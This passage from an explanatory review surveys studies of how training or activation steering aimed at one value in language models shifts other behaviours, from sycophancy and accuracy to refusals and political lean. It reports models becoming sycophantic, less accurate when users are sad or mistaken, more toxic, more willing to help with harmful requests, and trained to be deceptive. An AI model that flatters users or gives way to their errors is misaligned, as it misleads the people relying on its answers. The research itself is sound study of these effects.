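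The researchers trained eight open models, each with 8 to 13 billion weights. Three were base models, and the other five had already had some post-training. Each trained model then answered 6,360 requests about political topics, and a language model again listed the values in the answers.

DPO alone had little effect on models that had finished post-training. In the finished Llama model, it raised the share of answers expressing the trained value from 2.8% to 4.3%. A system prompt asking for the value raised the share to 16.2%, and combining the prompt with training raised it to 21.5%. Arora and colleagues measured the effects on other values, safety and human-like language in models with both the training and the prompt, so the prompt may have caused much of those effects.

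The values that rose together were mostly similar in meaning. Models trained on creativity often expressed innovation, and those trained on justice often expressed fairness. Empathy and understanding were common whichever value the researchers trained, so they are probably defaults rather than side effects of the training. Post-trained models also did not always adopt the value they were trained on. When Arora and colleagues trained and instructed such models to be deceptive, the values they expressed most often were transparency and accountability.

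As a side effect, training on any of the values made all the models more likely to express empathy and to validate the user's opinions and feelings. Arora and colleagues interpret this as a move towards sycophancy, although a model can validate a feeling without agreeing to a false claim. Models trained on humour also claimed more often to have a physical body. However, the models expressed desires of their own less often.

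Several of the effects on safety were beneficial. On a set of 500 harmful instructions called AdvBench, training on honesty, empathy, legality or privacy made the models refuse more often. Training on deception or violence made them refuse less often, as one would expect, but creativity lowered refusals even more than those two did. A developer who wanted livelier writing would probably not think to check for that. (AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the models also started refusing harmless ones.)

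Scores on general knowledge and maths hardly changed. Training on honesty raised the finished models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Measuring 49 trained values against 66

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more systematic version of this experiment. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. These values are much more specific than "honesty" or "fairness", such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone.

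The researchers found enough preference data to train 49 of the 66 values with DPO, using 4,000 pairs for each. They also trained the same 49 values with SFT, using 5,000 synthetic examples for each. They used four base models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, for eight combinations of model and method. Before DPO, they trained each base model with SFT on data that excluded anything related to the 66 values.

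The results were tested on 11,188 generated situations in which two values call for different actions. In one, a gardener who has just received a frost warning demands a definite yes or no about pruning some roses. A confident recommendation would satisfy the gardener but conflict with advising them to consult a local expert.

A judge model scored how far each answer supported a given value. Let $a$ be the average score for that value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ the average afterwards. The generalisation score is

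$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A positive score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative score is the share of the original support that it removed. Suppose the charity's developer trains the model to be even-handed between city and countryside, and its support for candour falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The score is −0.15/0.60, or −0.25, so the model has lost a quarter of its support for candour. If its support for respecting the user's choices rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the score is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

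The score can exaggerate small changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is half as large as the rise from 0.60 to 0.70, but it scores 0.5, which is twice as high. It therefore makes sense to look at the raw changes too.

For the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the average score was 0.33 for the value being trained and 0.18 for the other values (counting increases and decreases alike). The raw changes averaged 17 percentage points for the trained value and 10 for the others, so the average side effect was more than half as large as the intended effect. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's support for another.

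These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because random measurement error increases any average that ignores direction. Each situation also makes two values compete, so a gain for one tends to mean a loss for the other. But error alone wouldn't produce similar side effects in different models. When two models had the same kind of training, the rank correlation between their side effects was 0.87 to 0.94. Between DPO and SFT, it was only 0.58 to 0.69, so the side effects depend more on the training method than on the model.

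With DPO, the side effects in the OLMo model with 7 billion weights had a correlation of 0.93 with those in the 32-billion version. Developers could therefore save a lot of work by trying a correction on a small model to get a good idea of what it would do to a larger one. However, both models were trained on the same pairs and tested on the same situations, and the match would probably be worse if the pairs or situations differed.

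### Predicting side effects before training

Predicting side effects without training anything would take even less compute, but Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between values' descriptions was almost useless for this. They tested whether training on a value mostly affects values with similar descriptions. To do so, they converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compared the similarity of the embeddings with the generalisation scores. The correlation was 0.05.

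One likely reason is that a description shows what a value is about better than it shows how a model following it will answer. For example, two of the 66 values are acknowledging uncertainty when information may be out of date and answering well-established questions without unnecessary hedging. They have similar descriptions because both concern how confident a model should sound, but training on them could easily push a model in opposite directions. Avoiding padding and avoiding needless refusals sound less alike, yet both lead to more direct answers.

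When the researchers used the same embedding model but replaced the descriptions with example answers that supported or opposed each value, the predictions became much better. This is further evidence for the explanation.

The best predictor of the generalisation scores was the similarity between two values' persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.45. A value's persona vector is the difference between the base model's average activations for answers that support the value and for answers that oppose it, much like the direction in Goodfire's probe method.

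That is much better than 0.05, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the side effects rank. Part of the shortfall arises because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on candour may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects candour. But Liu and colleagues calculate that a symmetric measure could still reach 0.89, so most of the shortfall must have other causes. Persona vectors can therefore help decide which values to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

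Persona vectors may also help a developer choose values that work well together. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated one of the values into the conversation and checked whether the model went back to following its trained values. Models whose six values had more similar persona vectors resisted the inserted answer better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions did not significantly predict resistance.

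### Warmer models make more mistakes

The clearest example of a harmful side effect comes from training for warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the assistant's replies. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend while leaving every fact unchanged.

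The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average for any of these tests. When asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, a warm Llama model thanked the user for asking and replied that many products sometimes do.

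The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The warm models were already about 7 points less accurate on questions without a false belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra agreement with the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. General damage to the models doesn't seem to be the cause, because knowledge and maths scores stayed about the same in every model except the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so weaker safety training is an unlikely cause. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only slightly, to 7.0 points.

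In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations was not enough to cause the errors. The researchers also used a system prompt to ask two models to be warm. This had similar effects to training for warmth, but they were smaller and less consistent.

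These checks are strong evidence that the warm training caused the loss of accuracy, but they don't completely isolate warmth. GPT-4o's instructions for the warm replies included validating the user's feelings, and a model trained on those replies could plausibly generalise to validating the user's beliefs. A developer might get friendliness with fewer errors by leaving that instruction out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from human text, since people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to stay on good terms. The character explanation predicts this kind of side effect.

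Arora and colleagues contrast their results with these, because training on empathy didn't lower their models' test scores. They attribute the difference to their data, which came from preference collections designed partly to improve question answering. That may be right, but the two studies disagree less than it seems. Four of Ibrahim and colleagues' five models also kept their scores on the standard knowledge test. The errors appeared when the models answered freely, and increased when the user was sad or mistaken, so a standard test of knowledge or maths wouldn't show them.

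### Human value profiles and safety

Developers may also want a model to reflect the values of a particular person or group. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the safety of such models in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which describes people by how important they consider each of ten basic values. They trained 154 copies of the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, each on a different value profile. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes, and 140 came from people who had answered the European Social Survey. The copies learned to produce arguments that fitted their profiles and to rate statements accordingly.

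On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the value-trained copies had a 31% chance on average of producing a toxic continuation, compared with 17% for the original model. For copies fine-tuned on other material, the chance was between 5% and 18%. The arguments used in value training contained almost no toxic language, with only 5 of more than 8,000 samples scoring above 50% on an automatic toxicity scale. The value-trained copies also described social groups negatively more often than the original did, but so did every other fine-tuned version, and training on dialogue summaries had a worse effect than value training.

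The experiment doesn't include a model trained on the same arguments without a value profile, so it is hard to tell whether the values caused the toxicity or whether training on any arguments about divisive issues would have. When the researchers described the profile in a prompt instead of training on it, toxicity was 17.7%, almost the same as in the original model. The prompted model matched the profiles less closely, which might explain part of the difference between prompting and training.

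Choi and colleagues also looked for links between particular values and risks. Models that gave more weight to hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, were more likely to help with requests for sexual content or physical harm. A strong emphasis on power was associated with more hate speech but less help with violence and terrorism, while achievement was associated with less hate speech. Even universalism, which stands for tolerance and the protection of all people, was associated with more help with deception and unethical political campaigning.

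The paper explains many of these links with findings from psychology, such as studies that associate hedonism with delinquency. Some could still be accidental, because the two safety tests cover 25 categories of risk. That makes 250 possible links with the ten values, and about a dozen would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

A follow-up experiment makes a few of these links between values and harms more credible. When the researchers told value-trained models to disregard universalism, the average harmfulness of their answers to requests involving deception fell from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, while an ordinary instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.91. The same approach worked for political campaigning, and to a lesser extent on newer models that had no value training. A developer could use it to test whether an unexpected harm depends on the value they have trained.

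### Gender in GPT models: a possible overshoot

A correction can also push the value it targets too far. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, argued that this happened when OpenAI trained its models to be more inclusive of women. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, but the case still illustrates how hard it is to prove that a correction overshot.

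They first gave the models short phrases in the style of a young schoolchild and asked for the writer's likely name, age and gender. GPT-4 always attributed "I want to be a nurse" to a girl, but it also did so for "I want to be a firefighter" 80% of the time. The researchers scored the answers from 0, if the model always followed the stereotype, to 1, if it always gave the opposite gender. GPT-4 scored 0.31 on masculine phrases and 0.04 on feminine ones. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5 and slightly smaller for GPT-4o.

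The researchers then asked GPT-4 to rate how acceptable various acts would be to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 to 7. Every time it answered, GPT-4 gave abusing a woman the lowest rating, while its ratings for abusing a man averaged 4.2. For torture, the ratings were 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, a difference that could be due to chance. When they asked GPT-4 to rank such acts directly, it made no distinction by gender.

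Fulgu and Capraro concluded that fine-tuning was the likely cause. Abuse is more central than torture to debates about gender equality, so they expected inclusivity training to affect the models' answers about abuse more. GPT-3.5 also sometimes mentioned diversity when it explained its choice of writer, but a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it produced that answer. The researchers never compared a model before and after inclusivity training, so they didn't show that the training caused either result. The models could have learned the pattern for writers from ordinary text, since people tend to be more reluctant to accept boys who like ballet than girls who like football. The researchers cite studies of this reluctance.

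Later tests support some of the original findings better than others. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports that six models were all more accepting of violence in a good cause when the victim was a man. The gap appeared in all 120 combinations of model, act and stake, including those involving torture. This weakens the argument based on the difference between abuse and torture, because a general protectiveness towards women would produce gaps for both. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reuses the comparison between abuse and torture to separate this explanation from the original one, and reports large differences between models. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) describes models that explain the same misconduct differently depending on whether a man or a woman committed it.

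The finding about writers has replicated less well. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, five of the six models leaned the same way as GPT-4, but less strongly, and the asymmetry was statistically significant in only one. Two of the models answered "girl" more than 80% of the time when they had to choose a gender for a phrase that gave no clue. A model with that tendency would attribute many masculine phrases to girls even if nobody had trained it to be inclusive.

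A convincing test of overshooting would measure the same model at several points during the correction. If the gap started on one side of zero and ended on the other, the correction went too far. A gap that was already on its final side before the correction began had some other cause.

### From adding a value to removing a tilt

The warmth experiment suggests that, over a whole training run, removing a value doesn't have the opposite side effects to adding it. The gradient rule predicts opposite effects for small training steps. Warm training consistently increased errors, but cold training made only Llama 70B somewhat more accurate and left the other two models close to their original accuracy. Training a model to flatter less may therefore not make it more accurate.

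Removing a tilt is often a smaller change than the ones in these studies. Liu and colleagues trained on thousands of pairs that all favoured one value, and Arora and colleagues added a prompt instructing the model to favour one. The charity's developer only wants the model to choose the city project half the time instead of 70% of the time. Balanced examples might achieve this with much less disruption. In Nie and colleagues' survey experiment, the ratings of the other values stayed fairly stable, although behaviour changed erratically.

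On the other hand, a tilt in a finished chatbot may be harder to isolate than a value a researcher has just added. Liu and colleagues' DPO experiments began with models that had not yet had any training aimed at the 66 values. A commercial chatbot has been through several rounds of such training, and some of its good behaviour may have developed alongside the tilt. For example, a model that flatters users may also be patient with them. These experiments don't show whether it would stay patient if the flattery were removed.

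Many attempts to remove a value work by training in a different one. To reduce sycophancy, a developer usually trains the model to be candid, and to reduce a political slant, they may train it to keep its opinions to itself. Candid feedback and political reticence are both among Liu and colleagues' 66 values, so their method applies directly to these corrections. The developer could try the correction on a small model, measure the values whose persona vectors are most similar to the newly trained value's, and compare the results with those from a copy trained on the same requests with the original answers. Any difference between the two copies would come from the correction rather than the extra training.

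## Does adjusting a model's internal activations cause fewer side effects?

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can affect any answer the model gives. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal activations while it runs, so a developer can turn the correction down or switch it off. It still has side effects. In tests on small open models, steering did little damage to reasoning on multiple-choice questions, but it shifted the models' social behaviour and political views. In a comparison of 23 methods, any form of steering that had a larger effect than a well-written prompt also caused larger side effects.

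### How steering works

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in these activations, and shifting the activations along that direction makes the behaviour more or less likely.

To find the direction, the developer needs contrasting examples. The charity's developer could take pairs of equally good proposals and write two answers to each, one recommending the city project and one recommending the countryside project. The developer runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer ($h^+$ for the city answer and $h^-$ for the countryside answer), and averages the differences over all $N$ pairs:

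$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Whatever the two answers share, such as topic and format, cancels out, leaving only what consistently differs between them. If the city answers are also longer, $v$ is partly a direction for length.

The developer then chooses a layer and a strength by trial and error. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The best layers were about 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen. At the chosen layer, Raj tried nine strengths and kept the one that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three ability tests by more than a set amount.

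Finally, the developer applies the direction. With $\hat v$ as $v$ rescaled to length 1, the simplest method adds a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v$$

A negative $\alpha$ weakens the behaviour. The alternative is to project the direction out, the same operation that Sun and colleagues applied to gradients:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Subtraction and projection can give quite different results. Suppose one request produces activations with a component of 2 along the city direction and another produces 0.5. Subtracting 1 leaves components of 1 and −0.5, so the first answer still leans towards the city while the second now leans towards the countryside. Projection sets both to 0. But 0 isn't necessarily neutral, because the model's balanced answers might have a component of 0.8. A variant called ACE therefore moves the component towards its average over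 the negative examples. In the charity's case those examples favour the countryside, so the developer would do better to use the average over balanced answers.

### What else changes when researchers steer a model

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tried five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models against social bias and against hallucination (making false or unsupported claims), then tested them on 18 datasets that also covered sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgment and political views.

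They defined two measures. Let $y_d$ be a model's score on dataset $d$ before steering, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y'_d$ its score afterwards. Let $T$ be the datasets for the behaviour they wanted to change and $O$ all the others. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d} \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

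If steering raises the target score from 0.80 to 0.85, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.25. If three other scores change by 0.10, −0.10 and 0, the entanglement is about 0.08. Squaring the changes keeps the rise and the fall from cancelling out, but it also means that entanglement includes welcome changes as well as harmful ones.

Even when steering against bias worked, it closed less than 20% of the gap, perhaps because the models already scored well. But it changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated, in ways that were hard to predict. The researchers measured two kinds of bias, stereotyped answers about demographic groups and agreement with toxic statements. In Qwen, reducing stereotyped answers could make agreement with toxic statements worse.

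The effect of steering against hallucination depended heavily on the model. With two of the methods, steering against claims that had no source improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50% over its baseline but did almost nothing for Gemma or Qwen. Steering against answers that contradicted a supplied text worked more often. It also moved Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right, as measured by their agreement with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions. Across models, hallucination steering shifted views by up to 25% to the right and 28% to the left, relative to each model's unsteered answers.

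This result is striking for anyone correcting a value tilt because the intervention had nothing to do with politics. A developer also couldn't have predicted Llama's shift by testing Gemma first. Siu and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that models pack many concepts into the same activations, so a direction for one concept overlaps with others in ways that differ between models.

Overall, social behaviours (such as sycophancy) and moral and political judgments changed most. Their entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. Siu and colleagues also experimented on refusals, and this affected nearly every other area they tested.

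Two safeguards reduced the side effects. The first was a filter. By default, the researchers discarded any combination of layer and strength that moved the model too far from its original behaviour on ordinary requests, which they defined as an average KL divergence above 0.1. (Moving the charity's model from 70% to 50% would come close to that limit.) Without the filter, steering against hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

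The other safeguard was conditional steering, which replaces the filter with a check on each request and steers the model only if the request's activations are similar enough to a reference direction. This usually kept the extra effectiveness with much less entanglement. It failed on bias because questions about bias were too similar to the ordinary requests the researchers had used to set the threshold, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. The charity could easily have the same problem, since asking a model to compare two proposals is an ordinary request. Even where the method worked, some side effects remained. For example, conditional steering against hallucination left Llama more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

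The reassuring result for reasoning may not hold for longer answers, because Siu and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and didn't let the models reason first. Raj kept only settings that appeared to lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests, then tried them on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that models solve in several steps. Accuracy there fell by 10 points on average. Each test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average drop is large enough to worry about.

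When Raj tightened the limit to a loss of 1 point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was to leave the model unsteered. Of the 24 remaining settings, 9 still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 40 of 55 under a 3-point limit. Some of the failures under the 1-point limit were probably due to random error in the tests rather than real damage.

### Mapping and forecasting the side effects

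Siu and colleagues steered only a few behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered many more in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, concision and admitting uncertainty, and found directions that reliably controlled 47 to 52 of them in each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). They steered each of these behaviours at five strengths. At each strength, they collected four answers to each of up to 96 prompts. A judge model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

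For each pair of behaviours, the researchers calculated how quickly the score for one changed as they steered the other more strongly. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was not large, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale, but random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Steering some behaviours caused many more side effects than steering others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

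A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It runs from elaborate answers, with more initiative and deeper explanations, to terse ones. Length explains only part of this pattern, accounting for at most 19% of the measured effects. A developer who steers against a tilt should therefore check whether the model has also started to explain more or less. But about half of the significant effects barely changed when the researchers removed this pattern, so the developer should check for other side effects too.

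Many effects also depended on which of two behaviours the researchers steered. Gemma-3-4B admitted uncertainty more often when steered to be more thorough, but became less thorough when steered to admit uncertainty more often. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% showed opposite effects like these.

The usual way to predict side effects is to measure the cosine of the angle between A's steering direction and B's, as Goodfire did to score training pairs. The cosine is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. If the true effects have opposite signs, one prediction must be wrong. The best of several similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation in effects. Similarity between persona vectors also only partly predicted the side effects of training.

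Ong and colleagues' own method treats the two behaviours differently. They trained it on between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, whereas the full matrix took about 128,000 steered ones. From these answers they learned a probe $r_j$, which recognises behaviour $j$ from the activations a few layers after the steered one. They also learned a matrix $W$, which estimates how a change at the steered layer will look by the time it reaches the probe. The forecast for the effect of steering $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

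$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A made-up example shows how this lets the two effects have opposite signs. Suppose $W$ leaves activations unchanged, the steering directions are $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the probes are $r_A = (1, -1)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 0.5)$. The cosine between the steering directions is 0.6 in either order. But steering A changes B by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, while steering B changes A by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2.

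The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted would be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting size, and ranking behaviours by how much they usually change identified the largest side effects better, although that ranking requires measurements from earlier steering.

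These forecasts could help the charity's developer decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests. The success rates cover only the behaviours that the probes could recognise well, between 37 and 46 of the 67, so forecasts for the rest may be less reliable. The forecasts also predict a judge model's scores, which may differ from what people would notice. A second judge model largely agreed with the first, but human raters reproduced its ordering on only 4 of 15 important behaviours.

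### Subtracting a sycophancy direction

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used steering on sycophancy and similar biases, which are much closer to a value tilt. They gave five chat models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, together with a cue towards a wrong answer. They used seven kinds of cue, including a user saying "I think the answer is (C)" and a fake earlier reply from the assistant.

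The direction for each cue was a model's average activation when it followed the cue minus its average when it did not. The researchers subtracted this direction just before the model answered. For each model, they chose the subtraction strength that corrected the most errors while preserving at least 90% of the correct answers it had given despite the cue.

| Model (7 to 9 billion weights) | Cue-induced errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
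|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 20.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 15.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 7.4% | 3.6% |

A random direction of the same strength corrected less than 5% of the errors, so the choice of direction matters. Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how often the model gives in to a user's hint. If Mistral gave in on 100 questions and resisted on another 100, steering would fix about 13 answers and break about 10. If it gave in on 50 and resisted on 150, steering would break more answers than it fixed. Steering also slightly reduced the models' accuracy on these questions when the user gave no hint, to between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% under a random direction.

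The results were modest partly because the models don't seem to have a single direction for giving in to pressure. The directions for a user's suggestion and a fake earlier reply had a cosine similarity of at most 0.40, and in Llama it was −0.25. Each cue's own direction worked better than another cue's, so a developer would need to know in advance which kinds of pressure to correct for.

The models also answered only in single letters. When the researchers let models reason before answering in a pilot test, they found a much weaker direction that was largely unrelated to the original one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes another problem with two-option tests, where steering can push a model towards a particular answer letter, which can look like a change in sycophancy.

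Raj's test with free-form answers is more encouraging. Steering against sycophancy lowered a judge's average rating from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. However, the test used only 24 prompts, and the same approach failed for hallucination, where steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A developer should test a steered model on the kind of answers that users will receive.

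Gupta and colleagues think developers should also look at training, because most of this susceptibility wasn't there at the start. Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues. In OLMo-2, the share of known questions on which the model gave in rose from 5.3% before SFT to 57.7% after it. (Blank and colleagues found that a different kind of sycophancy rose in OLMo 3 during DPO, so neither stage is always responsible.)

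### Steering during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and developers can use them during or after training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) explains how to get the contrasting answers needed for a persona vector without writing them by hand. The developer describes a trait and instructs the model to show it in some answers and avoid it in others. This fails if the model refuses to show the trait.

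The obvious way to use the vector is to subtract it from a finished model's activations. Zeng and colleagues tried steering two open models towards 53 traits, and the traits that the models already showed strongly barely changed. Value tilts are also usually part of a model's default behaviour, but this experiment doesn't show how hard they would be to weaken. The researchers only tried to strengthen these traits, and a trait near the top of the scale has little room to rise. Steering towards two traits at once sometimes weakened both, so a developer with two tilts to correct should test the corrections together.

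In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the charity wants to fine-tune its model on useful examples that happen to favour city projects. Training changes the weights to reduce the model's error on the examples. If the vector already makes the model choose city projects as often as the examples do, that part of the error is gone, so training pushes the weights very little in that direction. When the developer removes the vector, the model should have learned what was useful in the examples without the tilt.

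In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine setups where the training data contained both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the answers were in French but gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the aim was to teach the model French without making it broadly misaligned. Preventative steering was among the best existing methods for keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the other. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour did worst overall. The researchers' own method, which replaces the steering vector with a small set of trained weights, did better on average than preventative steering, although the results varied too widely to say by how much. With all these methods, suppressing the unwanted trait more strongly often weakened the wanted one too.

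Riché and colleagues didn't compare preventative steering with steering the finished model, so it isn't clear which has fewer side effects. Preventative steering can stop a model from picking up a tilt in the next round of training, but the developer has to know about the tilt beforehand. The finished model then runs without steering, though the developer can't switch off the effects of the earlier steering. Steering the finished model can be used on a tilt that is already there, but any damage to other behaviour lasts for as long as the steering is on.

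### Compared with prompting and retraining

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) most directly compares adjusting activations with other corrections. The researchers used 23 methods to make two Gemma-2 models express particular concepts in their answers. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, whether it still addressed the request, and how fluent it was. The table shows some of the changes for the smaller model on English prompts.

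| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Steering with a trained direction and variable strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Here, the simplest kind of steering had less than a third of the effect of fine-tuning, with almost the same loss of relevance and much worse fluency. The trained version had the largest effect but also the largest loss of relevance. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, including tests of knowledge, maths, bias and truthfulness, no steering method on either model had a larger effect than the prompt without also having worse side effects. For most methods, stronger steering meant larger side effects.

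These experiments added concepts, and prompts may work better for adding a concept than for removing one. OpenAI's instruction about goblins suppressed the habit in Codex without getting rid of it. Still, the experiments don't support the idea that steering has fewer side effects than retraining just because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Steering does have practical advantages. It needs little data and no retraining; Raj built each direction from between 204 and 900 pairs of answers. It is also reversible, and its strength is easy to vary, so a developer can measure how the tilt and the side effects change together and stop before the side effects become too severe. Fine-tuning can't be adjusted as simply once it is finished. Some developers build the steering into the weights, but *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can then undo much of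 its effect on behaviour, even though the edit to the weights survives.

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 12 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked with models of 27 to 70 billion. They found a direction that measures how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant character, and used it to stop models from drifting into harmful or bizarre behaviour during long conversations. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for the component along that direction:

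$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Lu and colleagues kept a model close to its usual assistant character by raising activations that fell below a minimum and leaving the rest unchanged. They report fewer harmful responses with no loss of ability, which suggests that steering can be fairly safe when it intervenes only where something has gone wrong. But a value tilt is often part of the usual assistant character, in which case this method would preserve it.

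*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. Yang and colleagues found that, on the smaller Gemma model, 11 of 13 methods reduced the relevance of answers more in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English. If the charity's staff write in both English and Spanish, its developer should calibrate and test the steering separately in each.

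## Can a model be made politically balanced without becoming less accurate?

Some politically contested questions have correct answers, so a correction that makes a model more balanced could also make it less accurate. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In a 2024 study, models that learned to prefer true statements also came to prefer left-leaning ones, which suggests that the two preferences are somehow linked. A 2026 experiment made a model more balanced and more helpful on political requests, but its main results don't include a test of factual accuracy. Any loss of accuracy also depends on what a developer means by balance, because some definitions treat well-supported and poorly supported claims alike.

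### Training on facts produced a left lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. They started from three sizes of Pythia, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, and used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions
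- FEVER, which contains claims about entities in Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for police reform to address systemic racism, and the right-leaning one calls for giving the police more support and power. A reward model with no lean would give both sides the same average score.

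Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preference data also leaned left. Their lean also grew with size, but they differed in training data as well.

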